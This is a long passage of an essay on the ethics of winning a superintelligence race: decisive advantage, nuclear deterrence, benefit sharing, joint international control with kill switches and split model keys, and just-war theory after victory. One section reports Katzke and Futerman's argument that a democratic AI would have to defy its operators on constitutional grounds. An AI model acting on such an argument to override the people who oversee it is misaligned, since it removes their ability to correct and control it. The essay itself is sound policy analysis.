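The contrary argument is that self-improving AI would make the lead grow. In Anthropic's version, a company with more chips can run more experiments and so find better algorithms, which make its chips more useful. This would happen faster as AI systems took over the research. Katzke and Futerman don't endorse this prediction, but they argue that a decisive advantage probably requires something like it. If AI improved gradually, other states would see what was coming and catch up, steal the technology or attack.

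If their argument is right and A does have a decisive advantage, it is probably because AI improved very quickly once A was in front. A's lead would then probably keep growing whatever C did, so A would not need to stop C's projects to stay ahead. It might still need to stop some of them for safety, because a state a hundred years behind A could be advanced enough to make a plague. That reason justifies limits on dangerous systems, but it does not justify keeping C poor or dependent.

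Fearon doubts that any state could gain a decisive advantage over a rival with nuclear weapons. His main example is North Korea, which has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. Nobody can safely invade it, because it might destroy a city in return, and the vast American arsenal has not forced it to give up its weapons. Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction that goes to the side willing to run more risk, so a weaker state can win if it cares more about the outcome.

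Fearon argues that A could escape this only with a strike that destroyed all of B's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. The strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stockpiles almost at once. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and A could never rehearse them, so even a superintelligence could not say how likely the plan was to work. B could make the strike harder by adding decoys. A cyberattack on B's command systems would probably disable them only for a while. B could get around missile defence by smuggling a bomb into A, as criminals smuggle drugs. Fearon makes an exception for AI that could control people's minds, but he thinks nuclear weapons would then be among the lesser problems.

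Aschenbrenner answers that better sensors could find even the quietest submarines, swarms of mouse-sized drones could sabotage B's weapons, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each of B's missiles. Nobody can rule this out. But Fearon's point about rehearsal seems stronger than any claim about particular weapons, because A would be risking its own cities on a plan it had never tried.

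If Fearon is right, an AI leader would have a decisive advantage only over states without nuclear weapons. A nuclear-armed B could reject Aschenbrenner's bargain or insist on better terms. C could do neither without nuclear weapons of its own, so the regime against the spread of superintelligence would give C a strong reason to build them.

### The fear that a lead causes

When a state arms itself to feel safe, it can frighten its neighbours into arming too, which leaves it no safer than before. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma. Bass uses a warning that realists draw from it, that a state that seeks perfect security frightens other states.

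A lead in superintelligence would be an extreme case. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a survey of the arguments by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, begins with the premise that China would expect to be almost totally disempowered if only the United States had superintelligence. Either the Communist Party would fall, or China would stop being a great power. Katzke and Futerman argue that a nuclear-armed rival with that expectation might attack American data centres before the United States finished building superintelligence, because it might reasonably prefer a limited war to permanent subordination.

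One could answer that the dilemma ends when A wins. By definition, nobody can then attack A successfully, so A can be perfectly safe no matter how frightened the others are. Anthropic similarly says that, in its good scenario, an overwhelming American advantage would deter aggression.

This answer is inadequate because frightened states can do damage without winning. Fearon thinks that a state that expected to lose its deterrent might hide nuclear weapons in its enemy's cities, on the seabed or in space. He suggests that Russia has already developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences cannot stop, partly because it worried about American missile defence. If A faced threats like these, it would want to search more ships and read more messages, which would frighten the others further. A would also deter attacks on itself without giving B or C any protection against A.

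A could reduce the fear while keeping most of its lead. It could use its AI for medicine, energy and protection against cyberattacks, and choose not to build weapons that could disarm a nuclear power. B would then keep its nuclear deterrent, which would protect it better than A's promise of non-interference. A would give up the decisive part of its advantage but would still be the richest and most advanced state. This approach would not help C if C had no nuclear weapons. And few people would want a regime that was murdering its own citizens to keep a deterrent.

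### What the lead could do to the winner

The whole case for keeping the lead depends on A being a fairly decent state. Katzke and Futerman argue that winning could make it stop being one. If a superintelligence can overpower other countries' armies, the few people who control it can also overpower their own country's army, police and courts. Those people might be the managers of one company, the head of a project or part of the security services. Democracy would depend on their goodwill, and a coup would be much easier than it is now. A race makes this worse because the state has to develop the system quickly and in secret, so the public has no say.

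In the short version in AI Frontiers, Katzke and Futerman ask how courts could enforce their rulings against an agency that controlled such a system. They think a system compatible with democracy would have to follow moral or constitutional principles even when its operators told it not to, as soldiers should refuse illegal orders. They are not sure anyone could build one. If nobody can, they say, the best citizens could hope for is an enlightened despot.

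People who want democracies to lead share much of this worry. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which followed the January essay, Amodei warns that a drone army might obey unlawful orders that human soldiers would be more likely to refuse. He adds that AI could work out the most private details of every citizen's life from information that is already widely available. He wants the law to make autonomous weapons answer to courts, legislation and senior human commanders. He largely agrees with Katzke and Futerman about the danger, but disagrees with them about whether laws could contain it.

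A defender of the lead might reply that since the mid-twentieth century, a few Americans have controlled enough nuclear weapons to destroy any country, and the United States is still a democracy. That record is not very reassuring, because a president could use superintelligence to break up demonstrations, read his opponents' letters and replace officials who resign in protest, none of which he can do with a nuclear bomb.

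A better reply is that giving copies to other governments would not solve the problem of a few people controlling an overwhelmingly powerful system. B's rulers would gain the same power over B's people, and A's rulers would keep theirs. Katzke and Futerman argue that no state should build such a system and that states should agree not to. They do not say that a winner should share it. After A has won, their argument mainly shows that A must limit its own government's power over the system, whatever it decides to share.

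Aschenbrenner's reason for valuing democracy makes it harder to leave this to A alone. He says he values it because he doesn't know what the right values are, and he trusts experiment, competition and the correction of mistakes. A world with one unchallengeable state would have less of all three. If A's government went wrong, no foreign country could shelter its dissidents for long or show its citizens a better way to govern unless A allowed it.

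As a precaution, A could divide control of its systems among several institutions, so that no president or company could use them alone, and require a court order before anyone used them on A's own citizens. It could also publish the rules that the systems follow and let foreign inspectors check them. Voters would still have to be able to remove the people in charge. If they couldn't, the case for letting A keep its lead would fail, because it depends on A's government answering to its people. Nobody outside A could do much about it by then, so A should put these limits in place while its courts can still enforce them.

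## The view that the winner must share the advantage or give it up

Limits on A's government would protect A's citizens, who can vote and go to court. A farmer in C can do neither in A, even though A's systems might determine what her crops are worth and whether anyone could invade her country. Several writers would say that she has claims on A that do not depend on A's kindness. But the arguments that come closest to requiring A to share its lead support different conclusions.

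### Four things A could part with

Suppose that a fever kills thousands of people in C every year, and that A's AI could find a cure.

| What A parts with | What C would have | If A changed its mind |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | The medicine, or money from selling it | A could stop deliveries, but C would keep what it already had |
| Access | Use of A's systems over the internet, under A's rules | A could cut C off at once |
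| Control | A say in what the systems may do | A could ignore C, unless C could physically stop the systems |
| Capability | Its own copy of the systems, or a world in which A's no longer exist | A would need force to take the copies back, or time to rebuild |

Only giving up the capability would end A's lead. A could give every country free medicine and let millions of foreigners use its systems every day, and still be able to overpower every other country. Under joint control, A would keep the systems but could not use them against anyone by itself, provided that C and other states could actually stop the systems.

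The line between access and capability is less clear than the table suggests. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about what the United States could offer other countries, treats giving them unmonitored access to the most powerful American models as sharing power, not benefits. That seems right, because a general with unmonitored access to a superintelligence could have it plan a war.

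What A should share also depends on why it is sharing. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, use "benefit sharing" more broadly than the table does, to include sharing computing power and data, access to AI systems, and part of the profits. They find that some people want this to speed up growth in poorer countries, while others want those countries to be able to shape the technology themselves. A yearly payment might do a lot for growth, but would do little for a country that wanted to build its own AI or refuse somebody else's. They also warn that a powerful state could use sharing to push a weaker one into policies against its interests. If A supplied all of C's insulin, C's government might hesitate to vote against A at the United Nations.

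### Why everyone may have a claim to the benefits

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* that everyone in the world has a claim to benefit materially from technologies as transformative as advanced AI may become. They contrast Volvo, which let other carmakers use its three-point seat belt for free, with the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London who developed forceps for difficult births in the early 1600s. The Chamberlens kept the instrument secret for more than three generations to protect their business. Other doctors had nothing like it until 1723, when the Flemish surgeon Jan Palfijn published a similar device that he had invented himself. Gabriel works for Google DeepMind, one of the companies that would owe something if they are right.

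One argument for this view starts from human rights. Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of 1948 says that everyone has a right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits, and providing the health care and education that other articles promise requires technology. When a government can't meet these needs, the duty to meet them may pass to whoever is most able, which would be A after its victory. But this argument would require A to share only until people have enough.

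The argument from beneficence has no such limit. Someone who can do enormous good with little sacrifice ought to do it, even for people who are already fairly comfortable. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh admit that AI is expensive to build, but argue that the cost is small compared with the good it could do. A would have even less reason to refuse, because it has already built its systems and could send C the formula for a drug for almost nothing.

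They also argue from luck. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times as likely to die before the age of five as a child born in a high-income country, and neither child did anything to deserve the difference. People who think we must put right only the wrongs we have done will agree that this is unfair but deny that it creates a duty.

That reply does not work against the argument that AI is partly everyone's product. Its makers depend on centuries of mathematics, publicly educated engineers and miners in distant countries, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think that all who contribute are owed something. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued that people who merely receive a public good do not have to pay for it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that AI companies also collect public knowledge on an industrial scale and make money from it. It is less clear that every fisher and small child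 has contributed, but they answer that nobody could trace who did what, so the best practical course is to share widely. This justifies giving everyone something but leaves open how much.

Their remaining argument is that the rules of the world economy ought to be ones that people in poor countries could accept, because treaties and sanctions enforce those rules and they cannot opt out. A's victory would make this argument much stronger, because A might be able to write the rules of world trade by itself.

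None of these arguments shows that C is entitled to a vote or a copy of the systems. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh distinguish a claim to benefit from a right to a say in how others govern the technology, though they think that right probably exists too. They also accept that it may be necessary to restrict knowledge that could do serious harm and deliver the benefits through tools and services instead. The Chamberlens could hardly have helped mothers across Europe without showing other surgeons the forceps, but A could cure C's fever without sharing its AI.

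### Fabre's equal claims across borders

The political philosopher Cécile Fabre reaches a similar conclusion from within the theory of justice after war. *Cosmopolitan Peace* (Fabre 2016) holds that all human beings have rights to the freedoms and resources they need for a flourishing life, and that borders are largely irrelevant to who has these rights. A 2017 review of the book quotes her as saying that people should be able to "frame, revise, and pursue a conception of the good". On this view, A could not refuse medicine to a sick child in C just because she is foreign, or to a sick child in B even if B had started the war.

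Fabre thinks that some of these claims do not come from the war. In *War's Aftermath and the Ethics of War*, she considers a war that leaves millions of people without the necessities of life, or with much less than a lucky few. We might well call that peace unjust, but who should have what is a question of distributive justice, which applies whether or not anyone has fought. She concludes that a full account of justice after war must draw on theories of distributive justice as well as on what the belligerents did to each other.

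Unlike the limits on war aims, this gives C's people claims on A even though A never fought them. But it also means that A's victory did not create those claims. If the farmer in C is entitled to a share of A's wealth now, she was probably entitled to one before, and other rich countries owed her something too. Someone who thinks that rich countries today owe poor ones only emergency aid is unlikely to be persuaded. The victory does make A more able to give, and A can no longer use the excuse that generosity would let a rival overtake it.

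C might worry that if borders matter so little, A could claim that it would protect everyone's rights better by running C itself. Fabre does defend transitional foreign administration in territories that war has torn apart. But she counts freedoms among people's rights, so A could not justify ruling people in C just by meeting their material needs. Her concern for freedom is also the best support her principle gives to joint control. If A's systems decided how people in C could live, a say in how A used those systems might be part of the freedom they were owed. It's much harder to argue from her principle that C's government should get a superintelligence, because the rights belong to people and not to states.

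### Duty and generosity after 1945

Bass thinks that victors have some obligation to repair what a war destroyed, because the damage falls on many citizens who never agreed to the war or barely took part in it. He cites Michael Schuck's principle of restoration, which includes cleaning up battlefields, helping rebuild infrastructure and caring for innocent victims. A state that starts a war takes on more of this burden, even if its cause is good. Bass says the Bush administration took on an obligation to restore Iraq's water, power and hospitals when it chose to change the country's regime.

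Bass's example of principled rebuilding is the United Nations Relief and Rehabilitation Administration (UNRRA), which brought together figures such as Jean Monnet of France and Jan Masaryk of Czechoslovakia to finance Europe's recovery after the Second World War. Much of the money came from countries that had not been invaded, and some of them were reluctant to pay. The American official Dean Acheson recalled a diplomat's suggestion that he invite the Latin Americans to his sitting room, give them a drink and remind them of their Christian duty. Bass sees nothing wrong with the appeal but thinks the Latin Americans probably had no positive obligation to rebuild. The Marshall Plan, through which the United States helped pay for Western Europe's recovery from 1948, took what he calls "this generous spirit" a step further.

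If Bass is right, A must help repair the war's damage in B, and presumably in C as well if a cyberattack on B also shut down C's ports. A would not owe anyone a cure for a fever that the war did not cause, though providing one would be generous. Fabre, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh would say that A does owe the cure. Larry May's position is somewhere in between. *War's Aftermath and the Ethics of War* reports his view that a great many people are at fault in some war or have unjustly gained from one, so all of them should pay into an international fund for rebuilding.

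The disagreement matters to C because a generous state can stop giving whenever it likes. The Marshall Plan served American interests too, since a prosperous Western Europe would buy American goods and be less likely to turn communist. A would have no rival power to keep out of C, so C would be unwise to count on A's generosity for long.

These programmes are precedents only for sharing benefits. When Marshall aid began, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and a 1946 law stopped it from sharing its nuclear secrets even with Britain, which had helped to build the bomb. It came closest to sharing control with the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put atomic energy under an international Atomic Development Authority, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) lists the proposed authority among the precedents for a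 partnership to spread access to AI.

### States that were never at war

Bass gives the most direct argument for sharing control, though it covers only the occupied country. He wanted other governments to take part in rebuilding, and wrote that bringing them into the American occupation of Iraq was "not just prudent" but morally obligatory. If A used its AI to choose B's judges and award building contracts, his argument would be a reason to let officials from C inspect those decisions and overrule some of them. It would not give them any say over what A did with the same AI at home.

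C also has its own complaint. Under the law of treaties, a peace treaty between A and B cannot bind C without its consent. The rules about victory do not put C under A's power either, because they let a victor disarm or govern only states that have done wrong. Writers such as Bellamy and Pattison have included outsiders in their accounts of justice after war, as *War's Aftermath and the Ethics of War* describes, but mostly as peacekeepers and rebuilders, whereas C is an outsider that A's victory has put in danger.

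It does not follow that C should share A's power. A strong state has never owed its weaker neighbours a vote on how it runs its army, and being affected by a decision does not always give people a right to take part in it. If A's farmers switch to a better kind of wheat, C's farmers may lose money, but they can't expect a vote on what A's farmers plant.

C's case is much stronger once A starts giving orders. If A forbids C to train large models and sends inspectors to check, it is in effect making law for C's people. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that those who coerce people must be able to justify the rules to them, and this applies more directly to A's inspectors than to the rules of world trade. C should have a say in what the ban covers, who inspects and who hears complaints. So A owes other states joint control over the policing if it wants to police the world, and less if it leaves them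 alone.

C would still be at A's mercy even if A shared the benefits. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Benefit Sharing* warns that sharing may mirror dependency and that past international efforts have rarely reduced imbalances of power. C would be safe only if it could resist A's systems or if somebody other than A could stop them. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh mention, without developing the point, that widespread access to advanced technology might stop some parties from imposing their will on others. This is probably the best argument for spreading the capability itself, but also the one most threatened by the dangers of spreading it. A could reduce those dangers by sharing only defences, such as software that protects C's power grid, but C's engineers would want to check that A had not left itself a way in.

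### A jointly owned project

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes one way to share some control. It is a working note from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, and its author expects many of the details to be wrong. The plan is modelled on Intelsat, an international project that built the first global satellite communications network. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the supply of advanced chips. Members would finance the project, hire one or more companies to develop AGI for it, and ban the most advanced training runs outside it.

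The United States would hold 52% of the shares, and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would be for countries in good standing, which the draft treaty defines as those that have neither trained very large models without permission nor attacked any member. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%, but only countries could vote. A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders.

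These rules might restrain the United States less than they seem to. With 52% it could block any major decision but not force one through. But if companies bought the whole 23%, and only voting shares counted towards the total, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or about 67.5%, just over two-thirds. Only the rule about the founders would then stop it from forcing a major decision through, and the plan's draft treaty leaves that rule out.

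The physical safeguards might matter more than the votes. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States. The leaders of every founding state would have access to kill switches, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted model. Decrypting it would require two-thirds of the founders to agree. If these safeguards worked, no state could use the capability alone. Non-members in good standing would get cheap but restricted access, a share of the profits, and a promise that nobody would use the AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries not in good standing would get none of this and would lose their AI-related trade.

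The benefits for C could be modest. Half of the reserved 10% would be split equally among countries and half in proportion to population. If 200 countries qualified and C had 80 million people, or 1% of their combined population, C would own 0.075% of the project. It would receive $750 million, or about $9 per person, from a profit of $1 trillion.

Forethought concedes that such a small group of founders is unjust to most of the world's population, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to get any meaningful international control. Elsewhere Forethought says that other countries would influence only a few decisions, while the United States would run the project from day to day. A citizen of C might reasonably see the plan as an arrangement for A and its friends. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* does not claim that a joint project is the right approach.

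The plan also assumes that nobody has won yet. The other founders have leverage because they are part of a chip supply chain that A might no longer need after its victory. That is why *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) treats agreements to share power as feasible only if people work on them beforehand. A could still choose to adopt the structure by building data centres in other countries and splitting the keys to its models, though the others would find it hard to be sure that A had not kept a complete copy.

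### Objections

A's citizens could say that they earned their lead, because they paid for the chips and their engineers did the work while C spent its money on other things. Article 27 also protects the interests of people who make discoveries, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that those who contribute most may deserve more. They reject only the claim that the inventors may keep all the benefits. They say it is hard to explain how one party's work could oblige everybody else to keep away from something, especially if other people helped to produce it.

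Hard work can earn A income from its AI, but not authority over the people of C. A firm that makes the best locks in town does not get to decide who may enter its customers' houses. So this objection may reduce the share of the benefits that A owes, but it does little to weaken the argument for joint control.

Another objection is that sharing could arm a criminal regime. That rules out giving such a regime copies or unmonitored access, and giving it a vote on how to use the systems would be nearly as bad. Medicines are much safer to share, and A could deliver them through aid agencies. Money is riskier, since a government that no longer has to pay for hospitals can spend more on its secret police. Similarly, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes an international AI body that might withhold its research from some members for fear of misuse but would still share the economic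 benefits with them. Forethought's test of good standing would exclude a criminal regime only if it attacked a member or broke the training rules, so a government that murdered only its own citizens could still collect its payments.

A shared capability is also harder to keep safe. Forethought warns that more participants could make security harder and that bureaucracy could lead to incompetence. If an engineered virus were spreading and six governments had to approve the use of AI against it, many people could die during a week's delay, so the members would need emergency rules. But joint control might be safer than A's monopoly in one respect. If each state held only part of a model, a thief would have to steal from several states to get all of it, and so would a president of A who wanted to use the model alone.

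The objection to dismantling is the hardest to answer. A could delete its models and scrap its chips, but its engineers would still know how to rebuild them. South Africa built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them around 1990 and has not rebuilt them, although some of its scientists must have remembered how. But a nuclear programme needs large plants that inspectors can find, whereas a model fits on a few disks, and nobody could prove that A had deleted the last copy. Other states would also have to agree not to build such a model, or one of them would take the lead. Somebody would have to monitor them all, perhaps without systems as good as those A had destroyed.

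A could more credibly dismantle part of its advantage by scrapping the drone swarms and missile defences that let it disarm other states, and inviting inspectors to watch. Rebuilding them would take time and might be visible, so C would at least get some warning. But A would keep the AI that could design them again, so C would still have reason to want a say in how A used it. Joint control is therefore a more sensible demand than copies for everyone or complete destruction.

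### What each way of winning would require

On this view, C's claims are nearly the same however A won. C's people should share in the benefits, and C should have a say in any rules that A enforces on it. What A owes B depends much more on what happened between them.

If B began the war and lost it, B's people still have the same claim to new medicines as anybody else. A could collect compensation from B's government and send vaccines to B's clinics in the same year. Other governments should help control the reconstruction, including any AI that A uses for it. A does not have to give B the AI capability, and B could be kept out of any joint control until the people who started the war had lost power.

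If B submitted to A's threats, it may have given up its AI programme without having wronged anybody, and A's lead is safer as a result. B then has a better claim than C. It should get a larger share of the profits to compensate for what it gave up, and a full part in joint control from the start, because A's limits restrict B the most. If A won't agree to that, it should lift the limits.

If A disabled B's projects, it has damage to repair, and only in this case might repair mean handing over part of the capability, because replacing B's data centres would restore the computing power B needs to compete. A could reasonably refuse to rebuild a project that was about to produce a weapon or an AI that B could not control. But A should not be the one to judge whether a project was that dangerous, and it would owe B money for whatever it did not replace.

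If A only outgrew other states, there is no damage to repair, so Bass's argument about reconstruction does not apply. A's claim to have earned its lead is also strongest in this case. On this view A must still share the benefits, because Fabre, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh do not make people's claims to those benefits depend on a war. A must also accept joint control if it starts to tell other states what they may build. If it never does, the case for sharing power depends on whether it is wrong for one state to have every other state at its mercy, even if it never interferes with them.

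## Whether rules for the end of a war bind a winner that fought none

If A has outgrown every other state without force, its government can answer almost everything in Orend, Walzer and Bass by pointing out that their rules are about what happens after wars, and there was no war. *Present*, a review of how scholars use the term *jus post bellum*, reports that they often describe it as "law after war" or "the law of transition from war to peace". Under either definition, A has nothing to comply with. The rules also seem to need an aggressor who can pay compensation and stand trial, and a just victor who can collect the money, but B may have attacked nobody and A may have struck first.

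### Lazar's scepticism

Some philosophers think the rules are badly designed even for ordinary wars. In *Scepticism about Jus Post Bellum*, Seth Lazar rejects three positions he finds throughout the literature: that compensation should be a priority after a war, that victors should punish the guilty even if no legitimate international court exists, and that a state that justly intervenes in a country must then rebuild it. The last is often called the Pottery Barn rule ("you break it, you own it").

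Lazar thinks compensation would cost far more than its supporters expect, and that both sides would owe it. In *Endings and Aftermath in the Ethics of War* (2010), an earlier working paper, he estimates that a soldier killed at 20 loses at least $1 million in earnings. Like Bazargan-Forward, he thinks even a just war wrongs many of the people it kills, but he counts among them enemy soldiers who are morally innocent and contribute little to the fighting. Suppose A's AI killed 50,000 such conscripts, while B's attack killed 1,000 of A's people. For lost earnings alone, A would owe $50 billion and B $1 billion. Unless B had also destroyed a great deal of property, the aggressor would receive more than it paid, which few supporters of compensation would accept. Lazar suggests that if both sides have large claims, they should drop them and rebuild their own societies. After such a one-sided victory,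 dropping the claims would mostly benefit A, because it would owe more.

Compensation also goes to the wrong people. Lazar compares a rich landowner whose lands were destroyed in a war with a slum-dweller whose house was flattened. The landowner lost more money, but the slum-dweller may starve. If the estate was worth $50 million and 10,000 families lost homes worth $5,000 each, the landowner's claim equals all of theirs combined. If the families live in B, which started the war, they may have no claim at all. Lazar would help the families first.

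Like Orend in *At War's End*, he objects that innocent people end up paying, and adds that later generations can inherit the debt. Germans were still paying for the First World War in 2010. Deciding who owes what also means arguing about the war again. The UN commission that handled claims from the 1991 Gulf War took fourteen years to decide them all.

A's wealth and AI would weaken some of these objections. A could use its AI to check millions of claims in a few weeks, and could afford to both help the poor and compensate the landowner. But B's children would still pay for a war they had no part in, and a fast ruling on who wronged whom would cause as much resentment as a slow one.

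Lazar does think that aggressors and war criminals should be punished, but not by the victor, who can hardly be impartial after fighting the accused. Davida Kellogg, whom Bellamy quotes, argues instead that punishment is the "morally indispensable end stage" of a just war, even when the victor's own courts impose it. Lazar, like Bass, would put peace before punishment, since refusing an amnesty that would end a war sooner may not be worth even one innocent life. A's AI might get the facts of every case right, but people in B would have little reason to believe its verdicts.

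On rebuilding, Lazar imagines four people on a beach who see a child drowning. The strongest swimmer brings the child most of the way back and is exhausted. The others cannot insist that she finish just because she started. Likewise, a state that has borne the burden of a just intervention can expect other states to help with reconstruction. But A might not be exhausted, and according to the working paper, the burden of building peace should be divided by capacity, not guilt. So A would pay for most of B's recovery even if B was to blame for the war.

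The working paper has an example that fits A better. You may punch a haemophiliac who is trying to kill you, even though he might bleed to death. If the nearest hospital is hundreds of miles away, you can do nothing for him. If you are right behind a hospital, you only have to call for help, and it would be wrong to walk away. Lazar argues that your duty to save him must rest on something other than the fact that hitting him was justified. With an AI that could repair B's power grid in weeks, A would nearly always be like the person behind the hospital. But a passer-by who had never touched the man would have to call for help too, so A's duty to B's people would not depend on having fought them.

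### What Lazar would put in its place

Lazar thinks theorists of justice after war are partly right to treat the war as the reason anyone has duties afterwards, but make a basic mistake in assuming that those duties must be about correcting the war's wrongs. He thinks the main duties are to relieve suffering and prevent the resentments that cause new wars, and that they fall on outsiders as well as on the states that fought. He doubts we need a special theory of justice after war, given that nobody thinks we need one for justice before war. If we do need one, he thinks it should be a minor part of a broader ethics of peacebuilding. In the working paper he wonders whether even an ethics of peacebuilding is too narrow, and whether the subject belongs to a theory of global justice.

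What A owes C depends heavily on whether Lazar means an ethics of peacebuilding or a theory of global justice. An ethics of peacebuilding applies where peace has broken down. If A has simply outgrown everyone, peace has not broken down, and A would owe C little that it did not owe before. A theory of global justice would cover a poor farmer in C whether or not anyone had fought, as Fabre's equal claims across borders do. A's duty to her would also last longer than a duty to compensate, which ends when A has paid. If Lazar is right in this wider sense, A's victory would mean fewer claims for B's victims in A and more for the poorest people everywhere.

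Lazar's view poses a danger when the winner is as powerful as A. He argues that the rights at stake after a war, such as the right to compensation, are less weighty than the right to life, so we can pay more attention to consequences. A's officials might then argue, perhaps correctly, that C's people would suffer less if A ran C's ministries. In the working paper, Lazar says that victory can create "no new rights", and that even a just victor may not use it to interfere excessively in the loser's politics. But he offers this as a rule for ending wars, and A has not fought one. He would presumably object to A's taking over C, but his account of peacebuilding has a lot on C's poor and very little on C's independence.

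Rathour (2023) argues that justice after war needs its own theory because neglecting this stage leads to unrestrained endings and improvised solutions. That worry is at least as serious when a state wins without fighting a war.

### Bellamy's responsibilities of victory

Bellamy is also sceptical, but he would keep more of the theory. He contrasts minimalists, who only want to restrain victors, with maximalists, who think victors are also responsible for putting war criminals on trial, governing a collapsed state and helping rebuild its economy. Maximalists reason that war always does great harm, so victors must do more afterwards than secure their own rights.

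Bellamy thinks a duty to rebuild a defeated country makes sense for a state that chose to go to war to change a regime, but much less sense for a state that was attacked and may be too exhausted to rebuild its attacker. He also asks whether it would have been better for Rwanda's neighbours to stay out during the genocide because they could not afford to rebuild the country afterwards. And he doubts that there is enough agreement about good government for victors to have a duty to provide it.

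Minimalists work out what a victor may do from the wrong that justified the war. If the war was unjust, there was no such wrong, so they have almost nothing to say about the peace beyond the laws that protect civilians under occupation. Bellamy concludes, as Walzer does, that we should judge a peace separately from the war that led to it. He would make the victor's duties depend on the type of war, and have international institutions, especially the UN Security Council, oversee the peace.

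If B attacked A, Bellamy would let A rebuild B but would not require it to, because a defender may be exhausted and should not have to sacrifice lives and money for an aggressor. These reasons would be weak for A, which might have lost hardly anyone and could easily afford the money. Collective oversight would be weak too. If A were the United States or China, it could veto any Security Council resolution against itself.

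Bellamy does not discuss a winner that fought no war. He ties duties to types of war, which might imply that such a winner has no duties, but he also says that we can judge a peace without first deciding whether the war was just. It is a fairly small step from there to judging a peace without asking whether there was a war.

### When the fighting has to stop

Another part of the theory might apply to a winner before it has won. Moellendorf calls it *jus ex bello*, the rules on whether a war should continue once it has begun and how to end it. David Rodin, working on the same problem at about the same time, calls it *jus terminatio*. Moellendorf has four tests for continuing a war: there must still be an injustice for the war to remedy or prevent, the war must be proportionate to that injustice, it must be likely to succeed, and there must be no diplomatic remedy available. The last test requires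 a state to look for a diplomatic remedy, not just wait for an offer.

It can become right to continue a war that was wrong to start, for example if the army's departure would lead to a massacre. A war that was right to start can also become wrong to continue. A might have a good cause on the day B attacks but no longer have one a week later, when all of B's drones are on the ground.

These tests could also restrain a campaign that nobody calls a war. Suppose A has spent a year secretly corrupting B's training runs because it fears that B is building an AI that B can't control. If B offers to open its laboratories to inspectors, the fourth test would require A to accept and stop the sabotage. This extends the tests further than Moellendorf does, because he bases them on the death and destruction that war causes, and sabotage may kill nobody. Sabotage would therefore require less justification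 than bombing, but A would still have to justify it.

Moellendorf's test of just cause would be easy for A to abuse. He allows a state to continue a war to prevent an injustice that would probably happen if it stopped fighting, and A could always predict that B would start building again. He warns that such forecasts should make us less confident that a war is just. A's forecasts might be much better than anyone else's, but then nobody else could check them.

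### Subjection as the trigger

A's government says the rules for victors do not apply to it because it fought no war. The best reply starts from why victors need rules at all. Orend, whom Moellendorf quotes, says that without them the winner simply enjoys the spoils. On this reasoning, victory is a problem because it lets one state dictate terms to another that cannot refuse. War is the usual way to gain that power, but not the only one. The rules would then apply wherever a people is subject to another state's power without having chosen it. A people is subject in this sense when the other state can settle matters that are properly theirs and they can neither refuse nor appeal to anyone.

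Just war theory seems to imply that the rules for the end of a war also bind a winner that fought none, though theorists don't seem to have put the point this way. Suppose a fleet sails to two islands. The first fights for a day and loses, and the second surrenders when it sees the ships. It would be very odd if the admiral had to respect the property and laws of the first island but could plunder the second because nobody there had fired a shot. The law of occupation already covers the second island, since it applies even to occupations that meet no resistance.

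Subjection explains why A may not plunder a state, rule it or write its laws, but it cannot replace the whole theory. It doesn't explain why anyone should pay compensation or stand trial, because that depends on somebody having done wrong. It also doesn't explain why A should feed the hungry, which depends on their need and A's ability to help.

The objection that defenders of withdrawal raise against republicans applies here too. Weak countries have always had to put up with strong ones, so almost every large state would have a victor's duties. A large state would have some of those duties whenever a smaller one could not realistically refuse its demands, but that seems a fair description of how large states ought to behave rather than an absurd result. In most cases, though, the smaller state can refuse if it accepts the consequences, and the two states are then engaged in ordinary diplomacy.

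It is harder to say whether A has any such duties if it never uses its power. A duty not to abuse a power has to exist before anyone uses the power, or it would come too late to prevent the abuse. So A should have duties of restraint as soon as it could dictate to C. But A can have a duty to hand back control only after it has taken over a decision that belonged to C.

### The four ways of winning

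If B began a war and lost it, the rules apply on any view of what triggers them, and the writers disagree only about what the rules require. Orend would have A demand compensation from B. Lazar would have A send aid to families on both sides whose houses burned down, and leave B's leaders to an international court. Bellamy would allow A to do these things, but thinks A does no wrong if it only secures its own rights and treats B's civilians properly.

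If B submitted to threats, A can argue that the rules don't apply because there was no war. But Lazar's principle of no new rights should cover threats, as Cohen's principle does. Lazar's reason for it is that war involves so much wrongdoing that any entitlement it produced would be tainted. That reason might seem not to apply to a successful threat, which kills nobody, but the threat works only because of the killing that would follow a refusal.

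A would argue that B is bound because it signed. Grotius thought that terms a state had accepted out of fear still bound it, because otherwise wars could never end. Lazar rejects this, since he does not think a state may use military force to impose whatever terms it likes. Grotius's reason is also much weaker when there is no war to end and A has created the danger. If the rules apply only after a war, B must keep to what it signed. On the subjection view, B could ask to reopen any term that went beyond what it already owed, and A would have to justify the term on its merits.

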